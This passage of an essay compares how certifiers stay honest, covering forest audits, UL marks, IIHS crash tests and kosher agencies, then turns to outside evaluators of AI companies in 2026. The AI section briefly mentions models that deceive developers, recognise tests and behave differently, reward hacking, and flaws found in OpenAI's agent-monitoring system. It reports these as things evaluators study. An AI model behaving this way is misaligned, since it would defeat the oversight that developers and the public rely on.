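During those seven months, BM TRADA couldn't sign or certify new clients but had to keep auditing its existing ones. In June 2014, ASI similarly barred Bureau Veritas, which had also carried out the social audits at Rana Plaza, from issuing new forest certificates in North and South America (FSC Canada, 2014). Its 37 existing certificates there would stay valid if it fixed the problems within six months.

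Sparing existing clients is fair to companies that did nothing wrong, but it makes the penalty small. In the earlier example, exposure would have cost the certifier 2,000,000, and a false pass paid only if the chance of detection was below 2%. Suppose instead that exposure leads to a seven-month suspension, and that the certifier earns 2,000,000 a year, a fifth of it from new clients. The suspension would cost it about 230,000, and a false pass would pay if the chance of detection was below 17%. Damage to the certifier's reputation would lower that threshold, but only if clients prefer a strict certifier.

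How ASI finds violations also matters, because a certifier will probably be more careful in an audit that ASI is watching than in an ordinary one. During an unannounced assessment in India, ASI found what it considered a serious breach of impartiality by the certifier Russian Register and suspended it there for up to six months, according to FSC Asia Pacific's *ASI suspends the accreditation of Russian Register for chain of custody certification*.

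Some frauds are hard to find even with a careful audit. Timberbiz's *Action on potential fraud in plywood supply chains* describes an investigation by ASI and FSC into plywood faced with tropical wood. The investigation found that a Chinese group, Jiangsu High Hope Arser, and its manufacturers had exaggerated how much certified wood they had and sold uncertified plywood as FSC-certified. FSC suspended some certificates and terminated others. The companies had passed chain-of-custody audits, but an auditor hired by one company mostly sees that company's records. To catch inflated volumes, someone has to compare a buyer's reported purchases with its supplier's reported sales.

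## Safety marks, crash tests and kosher certification

Underwriters Laboratories (UL), the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) and the American kosher agencies have good records, even though UL and the kosher agencies charge the companies they judge. All three serve users who have good reason to check up on certifiers because they have a lot at stake. A fire insurer that relies on a false safety mark pays for the fire, and an observant Jew who relies on a false kosher symbol breaks a religious law. By contrast, a shopper who relies on a false forest label loses very little and probably never finds out.

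### The UL mark

Fires destroyed large parts of American cities in the late nineteenth century, and insurers began investigating the causes. *Competitive Third-Party Regulation* (Lytton 2014) describes how William Henry Merrill, an engineer, got money from a national association of fire insurers to test building materials and electrical devices. In 1895 his small staff carried out 75 tests on a budget of $3,000. By 1916 his organization, Underwriters Laboratories (UL), had stopped taking insurers' money and relied entirely on manufacturers' fees.

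Moody's made a similar switch in 1970, with worse results. One difference is that the fire insurers kept relying on UL's judgements at their own risk. They made coverage conditional on UL-approved building materials, sat on the councils that had to approve UL's test results, and kept investigating fires for signs that UL had passed a bad product or set too low a standard. Cities also wrote UL's standards into their building codes. Manufacturers needed a mark that insurers and building officials trusted, so an easy pass from an unknown laboratory was worth much less to them.

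UL also removed some of the usual reasons for leniency. It charged the same testing fee whether a product passed or failed, which is roughly what New York's attorney general asked of the credit rating agencies in 2008. It banned gifts from clients, and in larger regions it rotated inspectors among factories.

Passing a laboratory test shows only that the sample was safe. A manufacturer could submit a well-made heater and then sell one with thinner wires, so UL keeps inspecting the factory for as long as the product carries its mark. UL Solutions' *FUStart* (2023), a guide for manufacturers, says visits are normally unannounced and makers of electrical appliances can usually expect at least four a year. The factory must let the inspector in immediately. According to UL Solutions' *UL Mark Surveillance requirements* (2023), the inspector picks samples at random and compares them with a written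 description of the approved design. UL also occasionally takes samples from the open market, where the manufacturer can't choose which ones UL gets.

If a product doesn't match the description, the manufacturer has to fix it, scrap it or remove the mark. For fire alarms and other products that protect lives, manufacturers typically have to buy the labels from UL or an authorised supplier, and UL may visit a factory more often if it uses more labels.

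UL used to charge separately for failed tests and for notices of violations, which gave it a small financial reason to be strict. UL Solutions' *UL Mark Certification Service FAQs* says UL changed its billing to make costs easier for clients to predict.

The evidence for UL's reliability is favourable but fairly general. Lytton relies largely on a history of fire safety and on Ross Cheit's study of safety standards from the 1970s and 1980s. Cheit found most of the standards reasonable, and the unreasonable ones were more often too strict than too lax. He also considered UL's compliance checks highly reliable. But Lytton also draws on Cheit's study for the main documented criticism, that some of UL's standards were too low because UL had spent too little on research. Manufacturers have complained instead that UL sets high standards to favour some companies over others. Retesting a random sample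 of certified products bought on the market would be more informative than any of this evidence.

### UL as a listed company

In 2012 UL moved its testing and certification business into a for-profit company, now called UL Solutions, to compete with for-profit rivals. The company listed on the New York Stock Exchange in 2024, and UL Solutions (2026) reported annual revenue above $3 billion for the first time.

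The nonprofit that develops UL's standards, UL Standards & Engagement, still controls UL Solutions. After a sale of shares in December 2025, it held 62.5% of the stock and 94.3% of the votes, according to UL Solutions' *Prospectus Supplement* (2025). It had held 70.6% of the stock after an earlier sale in September 2024, and its extra voting rights end by 2031 at the latest. Its control limits the influence of outside shareholders for now. But it also benefits financially when manufacturers need more certification, which could encourage it to write more standards than safety requires.

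UL makes money from inspections. Ongoing certification, which includes factory visits and labels, brought in about a third of its revenue in 2023, according to UL Solutions (2024). This is a better arrangement than Gujarat's old audit market, where auditors could save money by not taking measurements. But about 70% of UL's most important accounts also bought its software or advisory services. If UL fails such a client's product, it could lose more than the inspection fee, much as Moody's could lose a credit-rating client by giving it a strict ESG rating.

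UL Solutions also says that it keeps about 99% of its 500 largest customers. If manufacturers rarely leave after a strict inspection, UL has little to gain from a false pass. In the earlier example, a strict report had a 40% chance of driving the client away, and an honest report was more profitable than a false pass at any detection rate above 2%. If that chance were 1%, the threshold would fall to 0.05%. However, the retention rate includes customers whose products never failed, and a customer counts as retained if it buys anything at all. The rate could also be high because inspectors avoid upsetting large customers.

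The company's own list of risks is more reassuring. In it, the company warns investors that bad publicity about a certified product could reduce the trust of "authorities having jurisdiction", which include building officials. If those officials stopped accepting the mark, manufacturers would have much less reason to pay for it.

### The small-overlap crash test

Car insurers fund IIHS, which buys the cars it tests, so a manufacturer can't supply a specially strengthened one. Insurers have contributed $600 million over the years, according to Schumacher, Teoh and Nolan (2026), in *Lives saved through the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety’s crashworthiness ratings program*. They have an obvious interest in accurate ratings, because they pay many of the costs when people buy dangerous cars. (Some ratings do rest on manufacturers' own test data, which IIHS verifies.)

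In its first crash test, introduced in 1995, the IIHS drove cars at 40 miles per hour into a barrier that covered 40% of the front. Eventually almost every model earned the top rating of "good", but people were still dying in these cars. About a quarter of the frontal crashes that killed or seriously injured their drivers were small-overlap crashes, in which only the corner of the car hits a tree, a pole or another vehicle. Such a crash can miss the car's main impact-absorbing structure.

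In 2012 IIHS introduced a crash test in which only 25% of the car's front hits the barrier. Claims Journal (2012) reported that three of the first 11 luxury and near-luxury cars tested earned a good or acceptable rating. The Mercedes-Benz C-Class and the Audi A4 were among the four rated poor. By 2016, 13 manufacturers had changed the structure of 97 vehicles in response, and nearly three quarters of those then earned a good rating, according to IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016).

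### Cars designed to the test

IIHS had run the test only on the driver's side, because every car has a driver but many have no front passenger. Its engineers then noticed that some redesigned cars had extra structures only on the driver's side. In Cars.com's *Driver passenger may not get same crash protection*, a spokesman said they had seen this "frequently enough" to try crashing the passenger side.

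They chose seven small SUVs with good driver-side ratings. On the passenger side, only the Hyundai Tucson would have earned a good rating. Three others would have been acceptable, two marginal and one, the Toyota RAV4, poor. The barrier pushed the RAV4's structure up to 13 inches further into the cabin than it had on the driver's side, and the door came open. The Subaru Forester looked the same on both sides but was only marginal on the passenger side. A manufacturer can strengthen one side with a different material or a few extra millimetres of metal, so engineers couldn't identify all the lopsided designs by looking at them.

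The manufacturers may not have meant to deceive anyone. IIHS acknowledges that it had encouraged them to fix the driver's side first if this let them improve more vehicles sooner, and the driver-side ratings were accurate. But a buyer who saw a good frontal crash rating would probably have assumed that it covered the passenger too, just as a reader of the Rana Plaza audits might have assumed that somebody had checked the building.

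The RAV4 did well on both sides in the older test with the 40% overlap. IIHS attributes this to many manufacturers selling the same design in countries that drive on the left, where other organisations run the older test on the opposite side of the car. No other organisation ran the small-overlap test. A second tester can therefore make a rating harder to game without being stricter than the first, provided it tests something slightly different.

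IIHS added a passenger-side test in 2017 and required a good or acceptable result for its top award the following year, as The Auto Channel's *IIHS Crash Ratings Mid-size Cars* (2017) reports. Nearly every vehicle it tests now earns a good rating on both sides. AutoConnectedCar's *IIHS Top Safety Pick Winners Protect Back Seat Riders in 2025* (2025) explains that earlier improvements had mostly protected people in the front, so IIHS then tested back-seat protection by putting a second dummy behind the driver.

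These gaps recur because manufacturers concentrate on whatever an influential test measures. IIHS has responded by studying the crashes that still kill people in highly rated cars, and by changing a test once nearly all cars pass it. In 2022 it dropped its roof-strength test, partly because a good rating no longer distinguished one car from another.

### What the ratings say about deaths

IIHS can compare its ratings with actual deaths, which few certifiers can do. Teoh and Monfort (2023), in *IIHS small overlap frontal crash test ratings and real-world driver death risk*, compared drivers in frontal crashes, adjusting for driver age and sex and for vehicle type and weight. Drivers of cars rated good were 12% less likely to die than drivers of cars rated poor. The reduction was nearly the same for cars rated acceptable, at 11%, but only 5% for cars rated marginal, which could be due to chance.

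The study probably understates the benefit in small-overlap crashes, which the test imitates, because federal databases don't identify them separately. If these crashes cause a quarter of driver deaths in frontal crashes and the rating makes no difference in the rest, a 12% reduction in driver deaths across all frontal crashes would mean a 48% reduction in small-overlap crash deaths. That reduction would be smaller if stronger structures also help in other frontal crashes.

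The older tests show larger effects. Farmer's *Relationships of frontal offset crash test results to real-world driver fatality rates* (2005) compares drivers in head-on crashes between two vehicles of the same type, one rated good and the other poor. The odds of death were 74% lower for the driver of the vehicle rated good (95% interval 28% to 91%). This design is strong because both drivers were in the same crash. For all crashes combined, the reduction was 34%, but the interval included zero. A 2011 study of side crashes found that drivers of cars rated good had a 70% lower risk of death than drivers of cars rated poor.

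Schumacher and colleagues estimate how many lives the tests have saved in total. They ask how many more people would have died if the share of cars rated good had never risen, using the formula

lives saved = D × E × (g₁ − g₀) ÷ (1 − E × g₁)

where D is the number of deaths in a year, E is how much lower the death rate is in cars rated good, and g₀ and g₁ are the shares of cars rated good at the start and in that year. If 1,000 people die, cars rated good have a 20% lower death rate, and their share has risen from 10% to 90%, the improvement saved 195 lives.

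| IIHS test | Introduced | Estimated lives saved, 1999–2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate overlap front | 1995 | 24,920 |
| Side | 2003 | 18,224 |
| Driver-side small overlap | 2012 | 3,592 |
| Roof strength | 2009 | 1,432 |
| Passenger-side small overlap | 2017 | 185 |

The total is about 48,000 if IIHS gets credit for the whole increase in good ratings, but some of that increase might have happened anyway because of federal rules, the government's own crash tests or better technology. Schumacher and colleagues reduce this problem by comparing only cars with certain airbags and stability control once regulators had required them. They also separate people who wore seat belts from those who didn't, but they don't adjust for drivers' age or the car's weight. They work for IIHS, which has an interest in showing that its tests matter, though their data on deaths come from a federal census that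 outsiders can examine.

They value the lives saved at $538 billion, nearly 900 times what insurers contributed. That ratio isn't the right measure of the program's return, because it leaves out what manufacturers spent on stronger cars and presumably charged to buyers. The program could easily still be worth its full cost.

### Kosher certification before and after the agencies

Kosher food is a harder case for a certifier because customers can't taste whether meat is kosher and no later accident will reveal it, whereas a fire or a crash can expose a dangerous product.

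For a long time, kosher labels were unreliable. In 1925 New York City's Department of Markets estimated that 40% of the meat sold as kosher in the city wasn't, and industry and consumer groups put the figure at 50% to 65%. By the late 1930s the city and state had 16 inspectors for 18,000 kosher food businesses. Packaged foods often carried a plain "K", which didn't identify the supervising rabbi. *Chopped Herring and the Making of the American Kosher Certification System*, in the Jewish Review of Books, says that in many cases there was no rabbi. Where there was one, the company often paid him directly.

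Producers still pay for kosher certification, but Food Safety News' *Kosher certification a model for improving private food safety audits* (2013) describes kosher fraud as extremely rare today. Food safety audits, which producers also pay for, have a worse reputation. A private auditor rated the Peanut Corporation of America "superior" shortly before its products caused a salmonella outbreak that killed nine people.

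Part of Lytton's explanation is that large agencies replaced individual rabbis. At the largest, the Orthodox Union (OU), food companies pay the central office, which pays inspectors fixed salaries whether or not a product passes. From 1950 the OU marketed its own symbol to food manufacturers as a way to increase sales. A buyer who found a mistake now knew which agency to blame. The agencies also keep decisions about religious standards separate from recruiting new clients.

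Buyers also monitor kosher certification. More than 12 million Americans buy kosher food because it is kosher, but only about 8% of them, roughly a million people, are religious Jews. Many of the others choose it for their health or because they avoid meat or milk. The observant minority reads labels closely and calls an agency's hotline if, for example, a product marked as free of dairy lists a milk ingredient. They also tell one another which agencies to trust. Less attentive buyers benefit without checking anything themselves.

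The most unusual feature of kosher certification is that agencies have to rely on one another. An agency that certifies ice cream has to examine the standards and inspections of the agency that certified the vanilla extract in it, because if the vanilla isn't kosher, neither is the ice cream. The two agencies may swap roles for another product. Five agencies control more than 80% of the American market, and a vanilla maker whose certificate they refuse will struggle to sell to most kosher food manufacturers. Choosing the most lenient certifier is therefore a poor strategy for an ingredient maker, whereas a New York motorist who passed a lenient inspection could drive anywhere in the state.

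Lytton also stresses religious belief. Many of the rabbis who run the agencies regard causing another Jew to eat nonkosher food as a serious sin, and they live and pray among the people who rely on their certification. This probably keeps many of them honest when nobody is checking.

However, the food being certified also shifted from butchers' meat toward packaged food at the same time. Kosher meat needs a specially trained slaughterer and constant supervision, so a butcher could save a lot by substituting ordinary meat. A factory can spread the cost of occasional inspections over hundreds of thousands of packages, so it has much less to gain from cheating. Lytton notes this shift, which makes it hard to tell how much of the improvement came from better certifiers.

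The error rates he reports are low but incomplete. The OU certifies half a million products each year, investigates about 500 suspicious uses of its symbol and takes action in about 50. That is one action for every 10,000 products, but it reflects only the problems the OU found. New York State's inspectors provide a better check because the agencies don't pay them. Between 2005 and 2010 they made more than 3,700 inspections at nearly 900 factories and found four violations of the state's kosher fraud law. Budget cuts eliminated ten of the 11 inspectors' jobs in 2011.

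WHYY's *Limits of federal regulation* reports that Lytton blames the credit rating agencies' failure on sellers paying for ratings. Kosher producers also pay for certification, so payment can't be the whole explanation. His work on kosher food suggests a better explanation is that a lenient agency risks losing the buyers and other agencies that make its symbol valuable. By contrast, many bond investors needed a high rating more than an accurate one.

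### Where harm is rare or delayed

Insurers can discover a bad safety mark only if enough accidents happen. Teoh and Monfort found that cars rated good had a 12% lower death rate. If two groups of cars had equal numbers of crashes, about 1,000 deaths would have to occur before a difference of that size reached twice its standard error. Tens of thousands of people die on the roads each year, yet Teoh and Monfort published their results 11 years after the test began. For a disaster that happens once in 20 years, an insurer would have almost no claims to learn from.

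Delay also weakens the insurer's incentive. The insurer collects premiums now, and the managers who accepted a worthless certificate may have left before the claims arrive. In a very large disaster, the insurer pays only up to the policy limit or until it runs out of money, and victims or taxpayers bear the rest. These problems also apply to proposals to link AI certification to insurance.

Kosher agencies don't depend on accidents, so they look like a better model for rare harms. *Private Third-Party Verification of Product Claims* (Lytton 2023) uses them to develop a general model for certifying qualities that buyers can't see. Other industries could copy the salaried inspectors and the public notices that agencies issue when they find mistakes. Having agencies rely on one another could also work wherever one company's product goes into another's. It would be harder to find a million buyers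 who read every label and would rather go without a product than accept a doubtful one.

Kosher certification also has an advantage that no safety certifier can copy. Rabbis disagree about some of the rules, but food made according to the accepted rules is kosher, whatever happens later. A car can pass every test and still kill its passenger because the tests covered only the driver's side. IIHS learned which tests to add by studying thousands of ordinary crashes. Where harm is rare, a certifier can still check that a company followed the rules, but it may not be able to find out what the rules missed until the harm occurs.

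## Outside evaluators and safety grades for AI companies in 2026

IIHS can study thousands of ordinary crashes to find out what its tests miss. Evaluators of frontier AI, the industry's name for its most capable models, have much less data because some of the harms they worry about most have never happened. They test whether a model can do dangerous things, whether it tries to deceive its developers, and whether the company's safeguards would catch it.

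Until recently, evaluators mostly tested a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why such tests miss important risks. A company may use a model internally long before releasing it, and the risk then depends largely on how well the company monitors it. A model may also recognise a test and behave differently.

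Anyone can try a released chatbot, but outsiders can't see how the company trained it or how it behaved inside the company. Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. Its answer is the embedded evaluator, an outside assessor who works inside the company, sees non-public information and reports conclusions to the public. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both promised evaluators "employee-like access", and Anthropic says it also signed a White House accord that commits companies to using external auditors or evaluators.

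### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR, a non-profit evaluator in Berkeley, California, had staff working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They wanted to know how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. If AI systems could do most of the work of building their successors, models might improve faster than anyone could make them safe.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the work on METR's study at about two and a half full-time people for just over eleven weeks. METR held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. Anthropic paid METR nothing but gave it free tokens (the units in which companies sell model use), which METR used mostly to analyse data.

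METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. METR was very uncertain about this figure, and wouldn't have been surprised if the pace were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

The main published evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025 the score had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than competitors' models.

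METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. If the rate of progress doubled, this would mean that progress without AI would be about 1.2 times as fast as before. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause.

METR could not have made the same estimate from public information. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, points out that someone looking only at released models could see a single jump followed by ordinary progress. He says that adding Anthropic's unreleased models makes that reading implausible and raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

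### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The report states that the company removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". The removed material included estimates of algorithmic progress, several intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other AI developers.

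METR was free to publish its main conclusions and to disclose which ones depended on redacted evidence. This is better than ratings shopping, where investors don't know that an unfavourable rating exists. But knowing that evidence is missing doesn't help readers much. They can't assume the worst, as buyers do in the unraveling argument, because Anthropic has a real reason to keep its methods from competitors. METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert who saw it might have reached a different number.

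METR's earlier *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* had fewer redactions. It covers the risk of AI agents going rogue inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and reports no important redactions other than those marked in the text. METR explained when it released the report that the companies could approve which non-public evidence appeared but had no editorial control. The difference may be due to the subject, since a measurement of how efficiently a company trains models is valuable to rivals, while a gap in its monitoring is mostly embarrassing. If so, deeper access will often lead to reports with more redactions.

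A company can also withhold evidence without redacting anything. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* says that Anthropic's February 2026 risk report contained no redactions for METR to comment on. Anthropic's report still relied substantially on non-public evidence, including an internal staff survey, and METR did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave this evidence out.

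A company can also limit an evaluator by narrowing the assignment. Partway through METR's autumn visit, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities. METR had not yet reached a conclusion, so this does not show that Anthropic suppressed a finding. But as with the basic audits at Rana Plaza, a careful report leaves out something its readers would want to know.

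### Whether METR could say unwelcome things

Anthropic may not have minded the finding that its research had sped up. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had already described AI building the next generation of AI as his first concern, and rapid progress may impress investors. METR's criticism of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report is a better test of METR's independence.

In the public version of that report, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Anthropic was less sure in the private version, which METR read. Its central estimate there was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but also considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's own indicators, and suggested that "roughly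 two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further, writing in a passage that Mowshowitz quotes that Anthropic seemed to have crossed its safety policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

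METR had been harsher in May, when it reviewed the February risk report and found that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low (METR, 2026). Anthropic's staff survey was small, and the company had counted a missing answer as a negative one. It had also overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating it completely. METR said it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the report alone, but accepted it because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model.

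Bot Mutiny reports that METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, found vulnerabilities in the system that OpenAI used to monitor its internal AI agents. OpenAI says it has patched the ones that affected production, but METR has not verified the fixes.

So METR does publish unwelcome findings. Readers have most reason to believe these, because an evaluator that wants to stay on good terms with a company has no motive to invent faults. A fail from a lax certifier is as reliable as one from a strict certifier for the same reason. METR's reassurances deserve more caution. In both reviews of Anthropic's reports, METR criticised the company's reasoning or wording but agreed that catastrophic risk was low. That may well have been true, but it is also the easiest conclusion for an evaluator worried about its access to reach.

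Criticism seems to have changed what Anthropic wrote. According to METR (2026), METR expected the company to revise its February report after the May review, and an earlier review of a report on sabotage by AI also covered both an original and a revised version. It is harder to tell from outside whether METR's reviews have changed how Anthropic trains or uses its models.

The terms have also varied between reviews. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, disclosed that Anthropic could have vetoed publication of their work. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers made only minor changes in response to its comments. Even an unused veto can matter, because evaluators may soften a report before the company sees it if they know the company can suppress it. According to the review, METR expected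 different terms in future. The redaction statement in METR's November report mentions a right to redact but no veto.

The October review was done without the broader access that Anthropic announced on 15 October. The arrangement gives six METR employees equipment, workspace and access to internal tools, but Anthropic kept the right to require some redactions, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

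### OpenAI's four assessors

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI announced a pilot with four outside organisations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Three days earlier, Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* had set out unusually detailed terms. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, will spend six weeks assessing how well OpenAI's internal tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing what its developers wanted.

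Transluce takes no fee, though OpenAI provides computing power, devices and temporary workspace. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will report what it requested and what OpenAI refused.

Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months, according to Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). If all six work full-time, this is nearly four times the effort METR put into its assessment of Anthropic.

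| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 11 weeks | 6 weeks | 4 months |
| Subject | How much AI speeds up research | Quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Whether models try to subvert their developers' control |
| Access | Internal data and about 15 interviews | A handful of models, selected tests and transcripts | Selected models, training data, monitoring records and staff |
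| Redaction | Anthropic may remove any non-public information | OpenAI may request removal of non-public information | OpenAI may request removal of confidential information, but not because a finding is unfavourable |
| Other limits | Anthropic dropped the check of its computing power | No published results on internal-only models | Restrictions on using what employees say |

Under Transluce's agreement, its staff will examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but they can't publish any results about such models. METR's estimate for Anthropic was higher because it included unreleased models, so a similar rule would have kept some of the most useful evidence out of the public report. Apollo Research also expects some of the most severe risks to appear first in internal models.

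However, the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive Transluce's complete, unredacted findings, and Transluce can take complaints about access or redactions directly to the committee. The committee has authority over the company, but Loblaw also had the authority to act on its auditors' reports and didn't. The arrangement therefore depends on what the committee does with the findings, and the public may never learn what that is.

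The other two assessors have different roles. OpenAI intends METR to look for misaligned behaviour in its largest run of reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards), and METR can set its own priorities within that run. Goodfire will analyse what happens inside the models, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks Goodfire's role looks more like contract work than outside assessment. The work could make the models safer, but it does little to help the public judge the company.

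### The promise of employee-like access

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised "employee-like" access in September, but Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to that. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, says that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages.

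Apollo Research may speak freely only with employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else gets in touch, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Apollo can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

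Requiring confirmation can be justified, because an employee may be mistaken or repeating a rumour. But employees often know where an assessor should look. Von Arx says, "They tell you what you're missing." An engineer with doubts about a model may not want to raise them in a conversation that OpenAI has to know about. Garment workers had a similar reason to be careful with auditors their managers had let in.

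Assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list, and OpenAI told NPR that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It also said that there are currently no standards for embedded evaluations. That point is partly fair, though Transluce plans to document its conditions using an existing standard, AEF-1. The lack of a standard also doesn't explain why the access falls short of what Altman promised. Transluce says that it and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with broader access in early 2027, but they haven't settled the details.

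Mowshowitz welcomes the pilot because it is voluntary and the assessors are credible, but he agrees that it doesn't meet Altman's commitment. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warned in September that such programmes might "not amount to much" if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if their findings had little influence on the company's decisions. OpenAI's terms include a good deal about access but very little about what would happen after a bad finding.

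### Influence without fees

METR took no payment for its assessment of Anthropic, and Transluce is taking none for its work at OpenAI. That removes the conflict of interest that did so much damage in credit ratings. But the companies still decide which evaluators to let in, what to show them and whether to invite them back.

Evidence from clothing factories and Gujarat suggests that choosing the auditor biases an audit more than paying for it does. If so, AI companies that don't pay their evaluators but still choose them have given up only the weaker source of influence.

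An unpaid evaluator can still lose its access to a frontier company by being strict. That access gives it influence, attracts donors and lets its researchers do work they couldn't do anywhere else. In the honesty condition, access takes the place of the client's fees. If an evaluator values its access at 1,000,000 and a harsh report has a 10% chance of ending it, the expected loss from the report is 100,000. METR acknowledges that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies. An overly generous report is also unlikely to be exposed, because hardly anyone outside the company can examine the evidence.

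The company can also offer evaluators jobs. One member of METR's team had discussed a job at Anthropic and turned down an offer. METR disclosed this and had a colleague with no such conflict check that person's work, which is a sensible precaution. But other evaluators can infer from the offer that the companies they assess may want to hire them. De Chiara and Schwarz's argument about regulators applies here, although Anthropic may simply have wanted a capable researcher.

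The equivalent for a whole organisation is an acquisition. According to Mowshowitz, The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down. The refusal is some evidence of independence, but the prospect of such a large sale could influence an evaluator far more than an ordinary fee.

Personal ties are harder to disclose in full. METR says that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies and that it works from Constellation, a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. In a hostile but detailed critique, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that an accountant with comparable ties to a client would have to withdraw from the audit.

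Gyges also traces financial links between METR and investors in Anthropic. Coefficient Giving, a large funder of non-profit work on AI, gets most of its money from those investors. Its former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president, Daniela Amodei. Under its old name, Open Philanthropy, Coefficient Giving funded the organisation from which METR split off. METR seems to have mostly ended that relationship, but its recent funding includes $10 million from a RAND Corporation programme that Coefficient Giving had funded. Gyges suspects that everyone expected the money to reach METR, but admits having no proof.

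*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) finds similar connections among the twelve members of the AI Evaluator Forum, an association that has published an open letter on how embedded evaluation should work. Rajiv Dattani, a METR board member and its former chief operating officer, was a founding adviser to Transluce. Page Hedley, who runs Guidelight, has worked for OpenAI and for the donor organisation Longview Philanthropy. Bak-Coleman asks how people would react if oil companies' investors funded the non-profits that judged oil companies.

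Shared ownership seems to have raised KLD's ratings of its sister firms, and donors who have invested in Anthropic could create a similar bias, because they would lose money if an evaluator damaged the company. But many of these donors fund evaluators because they are worried about AI, so they might be unhappy with a lenient report. The ties are a reason to check for bias, but they don't show which side it would favour. Tang and colleagues had years of ratings to check for favouritism, whereas there are only a handful of embedded assessments.

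A more practical reply is that few people know how to do this work. The first requirement on Anthropic's list is expertise in assessing frontier models, including how tests of them can go wrong. Many people with that expertise probably gained it at AI companies or at non-profits with the same few donors. A company might find it easier to mislead an evaluator with no connections to the industry. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access.

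That explains the ties but doesn't make them harmless. In Gujarat, though, the same audit firms reported more strictly at plants that hadn't chosen them, so changing who appoints the existing experts may make their reports more candid. It wouldn't remove conflicts of interest that come from friendships or marriages. Under METR's own test, a tie is a conflict of interest if a reasonable outsider who knew all the details would trust the assessment materially less. Many outsiders probably would if they knew about some of the connections that Gyges describes.

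The small pool of experts also limits how much anyone can check. METR has about 35 employees and Anthropic has thousands, according to Gyges. Two and a half people can investigate one question in some depth, but they can't watch a company of that size. They also depend on its staff to tell them where the important evidence is.

### Grades from outside

Graders who work from public information don't need a company's permission, so they can't lose access. The best-known grades are in the *AI Safety Index* from the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that in 2023 called for a pause in developing powerful AI. FLI gathers evidence from published documents and sends each company a questionnaire. A panel of outside experts then grades the companies in six areas, including risk assessment, current harms and existential safety, which concerns plans for controlling AI much more capable than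 today's.

In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI each received a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. xAI, Meta and the Chinese developers Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud each received a D or D−. None of the eight companies got more than a D for existential safety.

The companies don't pay for their grades, but FLI has potential conflicts of interest. Elon Musk, whose company xAI is among those it grades, gave FLI $10 million in 2015. xAI has never received more than a D, so there is no obvious sign of favouritism. FLI's largest donor is Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum. FLI also campaigns for stricter control of AI, which is a more serious concern because low grades help its case. Leaving the grading to outside experts reduces this problem, though FLI still chooses the experts and the indicators.

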